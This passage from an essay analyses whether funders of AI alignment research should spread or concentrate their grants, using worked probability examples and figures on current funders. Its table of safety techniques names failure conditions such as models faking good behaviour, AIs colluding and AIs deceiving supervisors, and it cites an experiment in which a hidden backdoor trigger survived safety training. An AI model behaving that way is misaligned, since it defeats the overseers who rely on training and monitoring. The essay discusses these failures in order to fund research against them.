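Since the argument is valid, anyone who thinks a funder should spread her money has to reject at least one premise. For each premise, the table gives a replacement that could make spreading the better choice.

| Premise | What could replace it |
|---|---|
| She cares how good the world is, not how much is her own doing | She wants to be fairly sure of making a difference herself |
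| She ranks gambles by expected goodness | She gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or avoids unknown probabilities |
| Projects contribute separately | One success is enough, or one project is useful only alongside another |
| Each further dollar adds the same expected good | Later dollars add less, and eventually less than a dollar elsewhere |
| Neither learning nor other funders change the value of the next grant | Early results show her where to put later money, or other funders fill some gaps and leave others |

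A false premise gives a funder reason to spread only if it is false in a direction that favours spreading. Suppose two projects each need $200 for equipment before they can start. The fourth premise fails, but a funder who splits $200 between them gets nothing from either. Contributions can also depend on each other in ways that favour spreading. Snowden's example, which Buchak repeats, is a charity that diagnoses a disease and another that treats it, because money for diagnosis does little good if nobody can afford the cure.

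Philosophers dispute the second premise most directly. Wu would rather have a 70% chance of funding 2,000 scholarships than fund 1,000 for certain, although he wouldn't take a similar gamble with his own retirement. Snowden thinks everyone should treat the two cases differently and maximise expected welfare when the welfare belongs to other people. Buchak disagrees, and holds that someone who cares only about doing good may still reasonably prefer to hedge.

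A risk-neutral funder also has a practical reason to want steadier results if a run of failures would make her stop giving. In terms of the five premises, the result of one grant would then affect what she can do with the next. The EA Forum Wiki notes that donors can lose heart when they learn that their gifts achieved much less than they hoped. The donation adviser Jack Lewars (2026), in *Most donors get risk wrong*, thinks that most major donors who took the same risks with their grants as with their investments would quit within about a year. A foundation with a professional staff should be less vulnerable to this than an individual, although its backers may lose patience too.

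### Uncertainty about which project is best

The most common reply is that nobody knows which project is best, so backing several must be wiser. Lewars says that a donor "won't know in advance which bet will win" and so needs to spread her bets. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 LessWrong post by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, similarly advises AI safety donors who are uncertain which strategies will succeed to "seed a range of approaches".

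The argument already allows for this uncertainty. In the example with chances of 60% and 50%, the two charities turn out equally good half the time, A turns out better 30% of the time, and B turns out better 20% of the time. If the donor moves $100 from A to B as insurance against having chosen wrongly, she gains 1 unit in the 20% of cases where B was better and loses 1 unit in the 30% where A was. On average she loses 0.1 units, the same as the loss from the split in the table.

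Being unsure of the probabilities can change which charity the donor should fund, but it doesn't give her a reason to fund both. Suppose she can't tell whether A's chance is 40% or 80%, and thinks the two equally likely. Her overall chance is 60%, so giving A everything still does 3.2 units on average. If she trusts her estimate for A less than her estimate for B and marks it down below 50%, she should give everything to B instead.

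Lewars supports his advice with a calculation that assumes 4% of risky grants are big hits. A donor who makes five grants then has an 82% chance of no hit, and a donor who puts the same money into one grant has a 96% chance. But if a project does five times as much good with five times the money, a hit for the second donor is worth five times as much, so both donors do the same good on average. The first donor's higher chance of at least one hit matters only if one hit is worth more than a fifth as much as five hits, as it would be if a single solution to a problem were enough. When a commenter asked why donors shouldn't give everything to the option with the highest expected value, Lewars called the suggestion "very defensible", though he would still advise most donors to back several options.

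The best reasons in *We need unhobbled donors* concern what other funders do, not uncertainty as such. One is that large funders will later expand what small donors have started. Another is that donors with different views will support projects that the dominant funders neglect. Both would lead to a range of approaches even if each small donor backed just one. Brian Tomasik recommends trying many charity start-ups to see which work best, but the benefit there comes from acting on the results. A funder who will never learn which project worked, or who has no money left to act on the answer, can't get this benefit.

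Uncertainty about values is harder to fit into the argument. A commenter on The Ethical Economist's post imagined two projects judged by two moral views. The first project is worth 4 on one view and −1 on the other, and the second is worth −1 and 4. Each project does harm according to one view, while an even split between them is worth 1.5 on both. If the donor gives the views equal weight, each project alone also averages 1.5, so splitting gains nothing. If she gives the first view 60% of the weight, the first project averages 2 and the split still averages 1.5. But these averages assume that a unit of good on one view is comparable with a unit on the other, and the commenter doubted that it usually is. Without a common unit there is no expected value to maximise, and the split looks much more attractive. The problem may be less serious for choices within alignment research, since another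 commenter argued that alignment work does well on many different moral views.

Splitting the money loses less when the funder can hardly tell two projects apart, because the loss depends on the gap between her estimates. If A's chance is 52% and B's is 50%, giving everything to A produces 3.04 units on average and splitting produces 3.02, a loss of less than 1%. Alignment funders often have to compare projects on evidence about this weak. The lower variance still gives them no reason to split, but a modest benefit from another source, such as learning which of two teams is better, would outweigh the loss.

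## When one success is enough: spreading grants to raise the chance of it

Much alignment research consists of projects that can replace each other, which economists call substitutes. Suppose one team finds a reliable way to stop a model deceiving its supervisors, and a year later another team finds a different way. The second method may be cheaper, or useful as a check, but it does much less good than it would have done alone, because the problem already has a solution. The case for giving everything to the best project doesn't fit such research, because it assumes that each project does its own separate amount of good. A funder choosing among substitutes should care mostly about the chance that at least one of them works, and she can sometimes raise that chance by spreading her money across agendas.

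### Two projects, then ten

Suppose that each agenda rests on one assumption, as interpretability may rest on networks containing readable concepts, and that this assumption has an even chance of being true. If the assumption is true, each project in the agenda has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. If it is false, they all fail. A single project therefore has a 10% chance of success. (These numbers are inventions too.)

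If the funder backs two projects in the same agenda, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8²), or 18%. If she backs one project in each of two agendas, and their assumptions are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The expected number of successes is 0.2 either way, but two projects in the same agenda both succeed 2% of the time, compared with 1% for two in separate agendas. The second success adds nothing, so she does better when double successes are rare.

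The gain is larger with ten projects. The last column of the table covers rival assumptions, exactly one of which must be true.

| Projects funded | All in one agenda | Half in each of two, independent assumptions | Half in each of two, exactly one assumption true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 18.0% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| Ten | 44.6% | 55.9% | 67.2% |

If a funder backs only one agenda, her chance of success can't exceed the 50% chance that its assumption is true, however many projects she funds. If she backs two agendas whose assumptions are independent and each 50% likely, the limit rises to 75%. If exactly one of the two assumptions must be true, the limit is 100%.

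In the two-project case, the split is riskier than funding a single agenda. If a solved problem counts as 1 and an unsolved one as 0, the variance is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure, which is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.148 for the single agenda and 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154 for the split. A risk-neutral funder prefers the split only because its expected value is higher.

### When spreading pays and when it does not

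Suppose the funder has already backed project A and is choosing another. The chance that at least one of them works is A's own chance plus the chance that A fails and the new project works. She should therefore choose the project most likely to work when A fails. In the example, the chance that A fails and the new project works is 8% for another project in A's agenda and 9% for a project in the independent agenda. If two candidates have the same overall chance of success, the better one fails together with A less often, so spreading grants across agendas helps when projects within an agenda fail together more often than projects in different agendas do.

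If the candidates' chances differ, the funder has to weigh the gain from independence against the loss from backing a weaker project. A project in the other agenda is a better choice than a second one in A's agenda only if its chance of success is above 8.9%, compared with 10% for the project it would replace. With so few grants, a small mistake about which agenda is stronger would cancel the benefit.

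Spreading grants does not raise the chance of a success if each further project in the best agenda adds its full 10 percentage points. Suppose researchers know that exactly one of ten versions of an agenda's method works, but not which one. Each version then has a 10% chance. Funding two versions gives a 20% chance of success, while funding one version and one project in an equally promising independent agenda gives 19%. Funding all ten versions guarantees a success. If the funder instead puts five projects in each agenda, each agenda has a 50% chance of containing a success, and her overall chance is 75%. Concentrating grants gives a higher chance here because each failure in this agenda makes the remaining versions more likely to work.

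The gain from spreading also shrinks when a second success is still valuable. In the two-project example, if a second success is worth half as much as the first, the split leads by half a point of probability instead of one. If it is worth just as much, the plans tie. This may be roughly true of some safety tests. Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon and testing whether it can break into computer networks guard against different harms, so having one test hardly reduces the value of the other.

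### When several safeguards must all hold

Some goals require several successes at once. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy sought both safety techniques for AI systems near human level and techniques that would still work on systems far beyond it. The first kind may fail on later systems, while a method for controlling superhuman AI is of little use if a catastrophe has already happened. Projects are complements when the success of one makes the success of another more valuable, as it does here.

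Suppose a funder has ten projects to divide between two such problems, each project has an independent 20% chance of solving its problem, and nobody else is working on either problem. If she gives all ten to one problem, she has an 89% chance of solving it and no chance of solving both. If she gives five to each, she has a 67% chance of solving each and a 45% chance of solving both. Even a risk-neutral funder therefore has to spread her money across the problems.

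Spreading grants across assumptions makes success less likely when a plan needs two projects to both work. The plan's chance is 2% if the projects rest on the same assumption and 1% if they rest on independent ones. A plan with several necessary parts therefore does better if the parts share an assumption, while a funder backing several alternative plans does better if the plans rest on independent ones.

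It is hard to tell which agendas are substitutes and which are complements. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field's research into agendas, and a companion page, *Orthodox Problems* (2025), matches these to thirteen problems. It lists 29 agendas aimed at goals that go wrong in new situations and 26 aimed at AI systems that could fool their human supervisors, but only three aimed at the danger that somebody else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first. If all these problems need solving, a thirtieth agenda on goals that go wrong may be worth much less than a fourth on unsafe deployment by others.

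These counts are a rough guide at best. The list of problems reflects one school of thought, and the review leaves out most policy work, where one would expect to find people trying to restrain reckless competitors. Having 29 agendas on a problem also doesn't mean that anyone is close to solving it.

### Which safety methods would fail together

The at-least-one calculation also underlies defence in depth, the engineering practice of installing several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times, but if the techniques always fail in the same cases, the risk stays at 10%.

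Dung and Mai then asked which techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique might not provide safety. They considered seven such conditions and seven techniques. The table gives their assessment of six of the techniques.

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they like | Very advanced AI; models that learn early to fake good behaviour; narrow retraining that causes broad misbehaviour; work that is as hard to judge as to do; good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations |
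| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI does the rating, guided by written principles | All of the above, and collusion between AIs |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same as for AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | The same as for AI feedback, except for early faking; the cost is unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change a model's internal representation of a concept such as honesty | Early faking; good behaviour that does not carry over |
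| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | High cost, which may put developers off; very advanced AI; possibly collusion |

The three methods at the top fit easily into the way companies already train models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. A funder who backed one project on each would therefore have nearly the same thing as three projects in a single agenda. Debate and representation engineering share far fewer weaknesses, and Dung and Mai think that together they could cover nearly all the conditions if developers can combine them. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over, as could every other technique Dung and Mai examined except Scientist AI.

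The table doesn't include the likelihood of these conditions, and a shared weakness that rarely matters should count for little. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and based it mostly on reasoning. But they also cite an experiment in which human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave) all failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a model. Experiments that try several methods on the same fault provide direct evidence of whether the methods fail together.

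Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of existing ones. Suppose developers already use a technique that fails 10% of the time. If researchers added a similar one that also fails 10% of the time, and it failed in 80% of the cases where the first did, both would fail together 8% of the time. A cruder technique that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, would lower the joint failure rate to 3%.

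This assumes that developers can use both techniques at once. Dung and Mai think the three feedback methods and representation engineering are largely compatible. Scientist AI would require a different way of building models, so a developer might have to choose between it and the others.

If developers must choose one method and can't tell which works, the benefit of spreading grants disappears. A funder who backs one project in each of two independent agendas has a 19% chance that at least one method works. But a developer who picks between the two at random ends up with a working method only 10% of the time, the same as if the funder had backed one project. If a test identifies the working method 80% of the time, the chance rises to 15.4%, compared with 14.8% for two projects in the same agenda. Better tests therefore make spreading grants more valuable, which gives a funder who does so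 an extra reason to pay for research on telling good alignment methods from bad ones.

### Covering the space of assumptions

Viktoriya Krakovna's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) is the best-known early version of this argument in AI safety. She observed that research groups worked under different assumptions, such as whether future AI would resemble current systems, or whether it would be a single agent or a collection of separately trained parts. She thought covering many assumptions made it "more likely that at least some of us will be right". On this view, a line of research is worth having if it fills a gap in that coverage. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but rested on assumptions that no other group was exploring.

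Krakovna's argument has the right structure for problems that need only one solution, but it leaves open how plausible an assumption must be before a funder should back it. That threshold depends on the size of the budget. In the running example, suppose the funder has split ten projects evenly between two independent agendas and considers moving one project to a third agenda. The move raises her chance of success only if the third agenda's assumption has at least a 29% chance of being true. With forty projects, the threshold falls to 1.4%. A large fund can therefore reasonably back assumptions that are too implausible for a small donor to back.

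Later events both support and complicate Krakovna's case. Her examples of AI systems were mostly agents that learn by trial and error, and none was a language model, the kind of system most alignment researchers now study. Someone who had covered every assumption she listed might still have missed the one that turned out to matter most. But she also mentioned a method that used human preferences to teach a simulated agent to do a backflip, and that method grew into the human feedback training developers now use on language models. Research can remain useful after the assumptions behind it no longer hold, so agendas are less likely to fail together than in the example.

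AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved into alignment research, made a similar case for what it called neglected approaches. It suspected that the dominant agendas had settled on ideas that were only locally the best, and that most plausible ideas remained unexplored. In a simple model, it assumed 100 neglected approaches, each with a 1% chance of being crucial. If these are independent, the chance that at least one is crucial is 63%, and with 1,000 approaches it exceeds 99%. AE Studio therefore favoured "many shots on goal", and its ideas ranged from copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy to using brain implants to make alignment researchers more capable.

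AE Studio assumed independence "for the sake of simplicity", but the result depends heavily on it. Suppose all 100 approaches can be crucial only if developers are willing to adopt an outsider's method, and there is a 50% chance that they are. If they are, each approach has a 2% chance of being crucial, so each still has a 1% chance overall. The chance that at least one is crucial then falls from 63% to 43%, and adding more approaches that share this requirement cannot raise it above 50%.

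The model also gives no reason to prefer approaches just because they are neglected, since 100 independent projects within a popular agenda would have the same 63% chance of at least one success. The case for neglected approaches is stronger when the popular agenda's projects share an assumption. If the funder in the running example already supports nine projects in one agenda, a tenth would add only 1.3 percentage points to her chance of success. A first project in an independent agenda would add more, even if its chance of success were 2.4% instead of 10%.

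Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means improving models by adjusting and correcting their outputs, and most of the industry funds it. It estimates that about 15 people work on the AE Studio programme described in *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*. The programme looks for methods that make models both safer and more capable, which companies would be glad to adopt. But if few such methods exist, many of its projects will fail for the same reason, however different they look. Its approaches are also less neglected than they were, because its non-profit offshoot, the AI Alignment Foundation, now receives money from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute.

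### Uncorrelated bets when time is short

Some large developers have recently argued for variety. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company's own researchers concentrate on scalable methods that need access to its most advanced models. OpenAI wanted outsiders to do "uncorrelated work" that would still matter if the dominant methods stopped working as AI advanced. This applies the condition for spreading well, because it favours projects likely to succeed where OpenAI's own would fail.

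The grant itself was less targeted. OpenAI's money let the fund support more of the applicants that had already passed review, but did not change how the fund chose projects. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff first judged more than 800 applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. Reviewers can apply all five criteria to one application at a time, but to find uncorrelated work they would also have to compare each application with the research that others already fund.

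The resulting projects are still varied. A group led by economists at Yale and MIT is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. It is hard to think of a technical discovery that would make both projects fail.

If very capable AI may arrive within a few years, a funder may not have time to try one agenda, watch it fail and move to another, so she would have to back several at once. But a short deadline also makes projects more likely to fail together, because every agenda that needs a decade of work would miss it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even a very incomplete agenda could help, because people could ask future AI researchers to continue it instead of relying entirely on the AI's judgment about what to study. Slow agendas could then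 still succeed, but they would all depend on AI researchers that are both capable and trustworthy.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out that different strategies make sense depending on whether advanced AI arrives soon or late. Because these assumptions conflict, two projects that each suit a different one come close to the case in the last column of the first table. Experts have also disagreed about what kind of AI to expect. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, seven experts expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model, while four expected something quite different. A funder who thought both views plausible at the time would have had good reason to back some research that did not depend on language models.

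### How to estimate what fails together

To apply this, a funder needs to know how likely each agenda's assumption is to be true and how closely the agendas' failures are linked. Experts disagree widely about how likely the assumptions are. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress in alignment research, from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, left his safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough.

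Such changes of mind can reverse the case for spreading. Suppose the assumption behind one of the two agendas in the running example is now 90% likely to be true, while the other's is still 50% likely. Funding ten projects in the likelier agenda gives an 80% chance of success, compared with 74% for funding five in each. The funder should put all ten in the likelier agenda, although an eleventh should go to the other.

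Surveys of researchers give a funder only limited help in spreading grants. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 experts rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research on their importance and on how much progress $10 million could buy in two years. Some averages rest on only three ratings. The experts rated each area separately, and nobody asked them whether two areas would fail for the same reason. Six of the ten highest-rated areas concerned evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so a funder who worked down the list would fund many similar projects. Evaluations can also complement the methods that make models safer, as diagnosis complements treatment.

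AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, from 2024, covers about 125 alignment researchers. Most did not think existing research covered the plausible approaches well, but they were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, two of the more popular areas, and least enthusiastic about theory. AE Studio, which was already committed to neglected approaches, took these results as support for them. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could check which agendas the same people tend to favour. That would show which beliefs go together, but agendas that appeal to the same people need not fail in the same circumstances.

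The written assumptions behind an agenda can help a funder judge which projects might fail together. Arb Research lists about a dozen for iterative alignment, including that deception is hard for a model that has not practised it, and that training a model towards what people want also steers it away from what they don't want. If deception turns out to be easy, many of these projects may fail together. Control research instead plans for a model that is working against its overseers. A control project may therefore add more to a collection of iterative alignment grants than another iterative alignment project would, even if experts rate the two equally highly. Arb's reviewers say they are not specialists in most of these areas and spent only about two hours on each entry, so a funder should treat their list as a starting point.

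She could also collect the missing information herself by asking each applicant which finding would make the project worthless. She could then group the applicants who name the same finding, whatever agenda they claim. For the strongest pairs, she could ask independent forecasters how likely one project is to succeed, and then how likely it would be if the other had failed. If the second estimate is much lower, the projects probably share an assumption, and funding both would raise the chance of at least one success by less than their separate chances suggest.

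## Diminishing returns, learning and other funders

The last two premises of the case for backing a single project are close to true for someone making one modest donation, but badly wrong for a foundation giving away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Its grants use up the best opportunities, it can learn from early grants where to direct later ones, and every other donor has to take its giving into account.

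### When later dollars do less

Suppose agenda A does 10√x units of good if it receives x million dollars, and agenda B does 8√y if it receives y million. A does more good than B with any given amount of money. But if a funder with $100 million gives it all to A, she does 100 units of good, and her last million adds about half a unit, while B's first million would have added 8.

She should move money from A to B until the next dollar would do equal good in either, which economists call equalising marginal value. The next million adds about 5/√x units in A and 4/√y in B. These are equal when A has $25 for every $16 in B, so A gets 61% of any budget and B gets 39%. With $100 million, this split does 128 units of good.

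The funder doesn't need to get the split exactly right. An even split produces 127 units, and she would still get 125 if she mistook B for the better agenda and gave it the 61%. Giving everything to B by mistake would produce only 80. Because returns diminish, spreading the money protects her against misjudging which agenda is better and sacrifices little output. This protection raises the average outcome, so a risk-neutral funder values it.

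How much she gains depends on how quickly returns diminish. In an essay on whether altruists should diversify, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, guessed that $1 billion given to him would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million (Tomasik 2013). Under a square-root rule it would do only 32 times as much, so his guess implies that returns diminish much more slowly. The table applies several rates of diminishing returns to the two agendas, keeping A 25% better than B at equal funding.

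| Good done by 1,000 times the money | Best share for A | Best share for B | Gain over giving everything to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times as much (square root) | 61% | 39% | 28% |
| 300 times as much | 78% | 22% | 4% |
| 500 times as much | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 times as much (no decline) | 100% | 0% | none |

Tomasik was guessing about a donor's whole portfolio, and a single agenda with few qualified researchers probably runs out of good uses for money sooner. Still, a funder who cites diminishing returns as her reason for splitting her money between agendas needs some idea of how fast they diminish. At the slower rates, she should give most of her money to the better agenda, and she would lose very little by giving that agenda all of it.

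The square-root rule also exaggerates the case for giving something to every agenda, because it makes the first dollar in each one enormously valuable. Suppose instead that the first million in A does 10 units of good, the first million in B does 4, and each further million in either does 0.05 less than the one before. The next dollar does more good in A until A has received $120 million. A funder with $100 million should therefore give nothing to B, while one with $200 million should give A $160 million and B $40 million. As the budget grows, a funder should add agendas in order of how much good their first million does.

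Tomasik used the same reasoning to distinguish large charities from new ones. If a charity is big and can keep expanding, he thought donors should be roughly risk-neutral and shouldn't diversify. He recommended risk aversion and diversification for small start-ups, because the first money may decide whether the project exists at all, the first few employees are often the best it will ever hire, and some research questions become less valuable the longer a team works on them. A start-up may therefore be an excellent place to give $100,000 but a poor place to give $10 million. Tomasik doubted that a rich donor could avoid the problem by backing hundreds of start-ups, because she would know less about each one and choose worse.

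### Paying to find out

Tomasik's other reason to spread money among start-ups was to learn which ones work. Suppose a funder has $1 million now and will have $10 million later. Agenda A does 5 units of good per $1 million. Agenda B is equally likely to do 8 units per $1 million or none, and she will learn which after spending $1 million on it.

| First $1 million | Later $10 million | Possible totals | Average |
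|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 55 for certain | 55 |
| B | B if it works, otherwise A | 88 or 50 | 69 |
| B | B whatever happens | 88 or 0 | 44 |

A risk-neutral funder should try B first, even though B is worth 4 units per $1 million on average and A is worth 5. She gives up 1 unit on average in the first round, but half the time she discovers that she can do 3 more units of good with each of the ten later millions. That is a gain of 30 units half the time, or 15 on average. Learning can therefore justify funding an apparently worse project. This reason doesn't depend on wanting steadier results, since trying B gives her a wider spread of outcomes than funding A.

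A trial can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail. With $10 million to spend later, she should try B first as long as its chance of working is above about 13%. But the trial's result has to be reasonably reliable. If it is correct 80% of the time, trying B first averages 61 units. At 65%, trying B first only ties with A, and below that she would do better to skip the trial.

Alignment grants usually end long before anyone knows whether the idea behind them was right. A funder can still see whether the team recruits good people, finishes experiments and persuades others to use its methods. She can therefore learn more about teams than about agendas, and she should discount the value of a trial that would only tell her about the team.

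The value of learning is a reason to spread money across several options at once when they are worth testing and a small sum is enough to test each. Suppose a third agenda, C, has the same prospects as B but succeeds or fails independently, and half a million dollars is enough to reveal whether either works. If the funder splits her first million between B and C, there is a 75% chance that at least one works, and she averages 76.5 units instead of 69. If each test needs a full million, she learns nothing from the same split and ends up with 54 units, which is worse than ignoring both. A funder who wants to learn should therefore run as many tests as she can fund adequately.

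A trial is useful only if the funder can act on the result, so its value also depends on how much money she will have later. If her budget is about to grow quickly, a small trial now can improve how she spends a much larger sum. This applies to AI safety. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new donors, many of whom would get their money from AI companies' share listings.

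### Working around other donors

Returns to an agenda diminish with its total funding from all donors, so a donor deciding where to give has to consider what others have given. Suppose the square-root rules above apply and other funders have already given $80 million to agenda A and $20 million to agenda B. The next $1 million would do about 0.56 units of good in A and 0.89 in B. A small donor should therefore give only to B, although it is the weaker agenda, until it has received another $31 million.

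If she had $1 million and split it 61–39, the ideal ratio for the field, she would do 23% less good than by giving it all to B. If she copied the field's actual split, she would do 30% less good. The field as a whole should spread its money, but she contributes most to that by filling the largest gap.

She also has to predict what other donors will do next, and they may be trying to predict what she will do. *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”*, a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill the same charity's funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they can give elsewhere, so neither has a reason to be honest about their plans.

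Suppose Alice and Bob have $100,000 each. Their shared favourite needs $100,000 and is worth 10 to each of them. Each also has a second choice, worth 6 to the donor who likes it and 1 to the other. The first figure in each pair is the value to Alice.

| | Bob funds the favourite | Bob funds his second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the favourite | 10, 10 (half the money is wasted) | 11, 16 |
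| Alice funds her second choice | 16, 11 | 7, 7 |

Alice and Bob each do best if the other pays for the charity they both like most. If both wait for the other to pay, it gets nothing. If they split its cost evenly and give the rest to their second choices, each gets 13.5. The problem arises only because they disagree about the second choice, since they wouldn't care who paid for what if they valued every charity identically.

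Large funders have tried to avoid this problem by promising to cover only a fixed share of each gap, so that a small donor's gift adds to theirs instead of replacing it. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging*, a 2016 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, points out that this works less well when an unfilled gap carries over to the next year. ("Funging" is donors' slang for cutting one's own gift because somebody else has given.) Suppose a project needs $100,000 and a foundation pays half of whatever is missing each year. If a small donor adds $10,000 in the first year, the foundation still pays $50,000 that year. But the gap in the second year is then $40,000 instead of $50,000, so the foundation pays $20,000 instead of $25,000. Half the small donor's gift has now replaced foundation money, and most of the rest will do so in later years.

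The foundation can still use the money she replaced for other grants, so in effect the small donor has given to whatever it would fund next. That is a good result if she trusts the foundation's judgment, but she may be disappointed if she chose the project because she didn't trust it.

One donor's gift sometimes brings in another's. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can make room for roughly one more from Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main backer. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that second dollar on something else, so the gain from it is the difference in value between the two uses.

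### Who funds alignment research

The total good a small donor can do therefore depends on how concentrated the field's money is. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes very rapid growth, with $352 million committed in August 2026 alone. The other funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs its own funds, as its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) covers its latest completed round. Oliver Habryka launched the Lightcone Commons platform in 2026 so that several funders could choose grants together. The table also includes the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

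| Funder | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $50 million in 2025 | Everything it directed, for all catastrophic risks |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.9 million in 2025 | All causes, most of it AI |
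| Alignment Project | £27 million in all, from its launch in July 2025 to its first awards | Alignment research only |
| Lightcone Commons | About $20 million planned for its first round in 2026 | All causes |

The figures measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants at 86%, or about $30 million. Tallinn also pledged $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, pledged about $5 million, so some donors appear in more than one row.

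Coefficient Giving counts grants when it commits the money, and many of them last several years. Its 2026 commitments include more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years, and its staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The jump to $1 billion therefore overstates how much more researchers will spend this year.

Totals for the whole field vary even more. In 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI in 2024, of which the $168 million in the table would be only 22% to 37%. But in the same article, Coefficient Giving describes its own giving and that of Good Ventures as a concentrated share of the field. The broader estimate probably includes work on AI policy, which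 the description of the $168 million does not mention, so these numbers don't show how much one funder dominates alignment research in particular.

Coefficient Giving is big enough to change the value of the next dollar by itself. Its commitments will have grown about sixfold in two years. If opportunities had stayed the same and returns followed the square-root rule, the next dollar would now do about 40% as much good as it did in 2024. But opportunities have changed, because more researchers want to work on safety and AI models have become useful research tools. Coefficient Giving says it is finding many exciting projects, but it still plans to turn down good ones to concentrate on the most important.

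Coefficient Giving's advice to other donors suggests that marginal value varies widely across the field. In 2025 it claimed that it could typically point them to gifts two to five times as cost-effective as the last AI safety grants Good Ventures was making. Some of these gifts were to groups that Good Ventures was unwilling to fund, such as certain conservative organisations working on AI policy. Under the square-root rule, a project whose next dollar does twice as much good needs four times its present funding before its marginal value falls to the level of those last grants, and one that is five times as good needs 25 times its funding. The estimate may be too high, because Coefficient Giving was trying to attract donors when it published it. But Good Ventures' restrictions are a plausible explanation for the gap, since a funder can't equalise marginal value across projects it won't fund.

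Coefficient Giving also acknowledged that it had been slow to respond as AI models improved and technical safety work became more valuable. It was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had helped to correct this mistake by making independent grants in the meantime. An independent funder is most useful when her judgment differs from the dominant funder's and turns out to be right.

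### Hedging across timelines

Coefficient Giving also divides its work among different possible arrival dates for transformative AI. In 2025 it created a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams are organised by subject and hedge across a range of dates.

Diminishing returns give a risk-neutral funder a reason to split her money between scenarios. Suppose there is a 40% chance that such AI arrives soon, that some projects are useful only if it does and others only if it doesn't, and that the value of each kind, when useful, is the same multiple of the square root of spending. The funder equalises expected marginal value by spending 31% of her money on the early case and 69% on the late one. These shares are proportional to the squares of the probabilities (0.16 and 0.36), so the likelier case gets a larger share than its 60% probability.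 If returns did not diminish, she should put everything into the late case.

In practice the two kinds of project overlap. Coefficient Giving thinks most of its work is worth doing even if advanced AI is a long way off, so it gives up less by preparing for an early arrival. It also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. This would favour spending quickly even if its staff were unsure when to expect advanced AI.

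### One grant, several bets

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant seems to concentrate its funding rather than diversify it. It promised $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit under Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the AI Security Institute. That is almost as much as it committed to all AI safety work in 2024, and more than four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute to all causes in 2025.

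Resolution is spreading the money across a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets, "all of which could fail", according to its launch post. The areas it hopes to cover include ways for weaker supervisors to oversee stronger AI, the mathematics of how networks learn, and the game theory of AI systems. Each research director would have considerable freedom over the work's direction.

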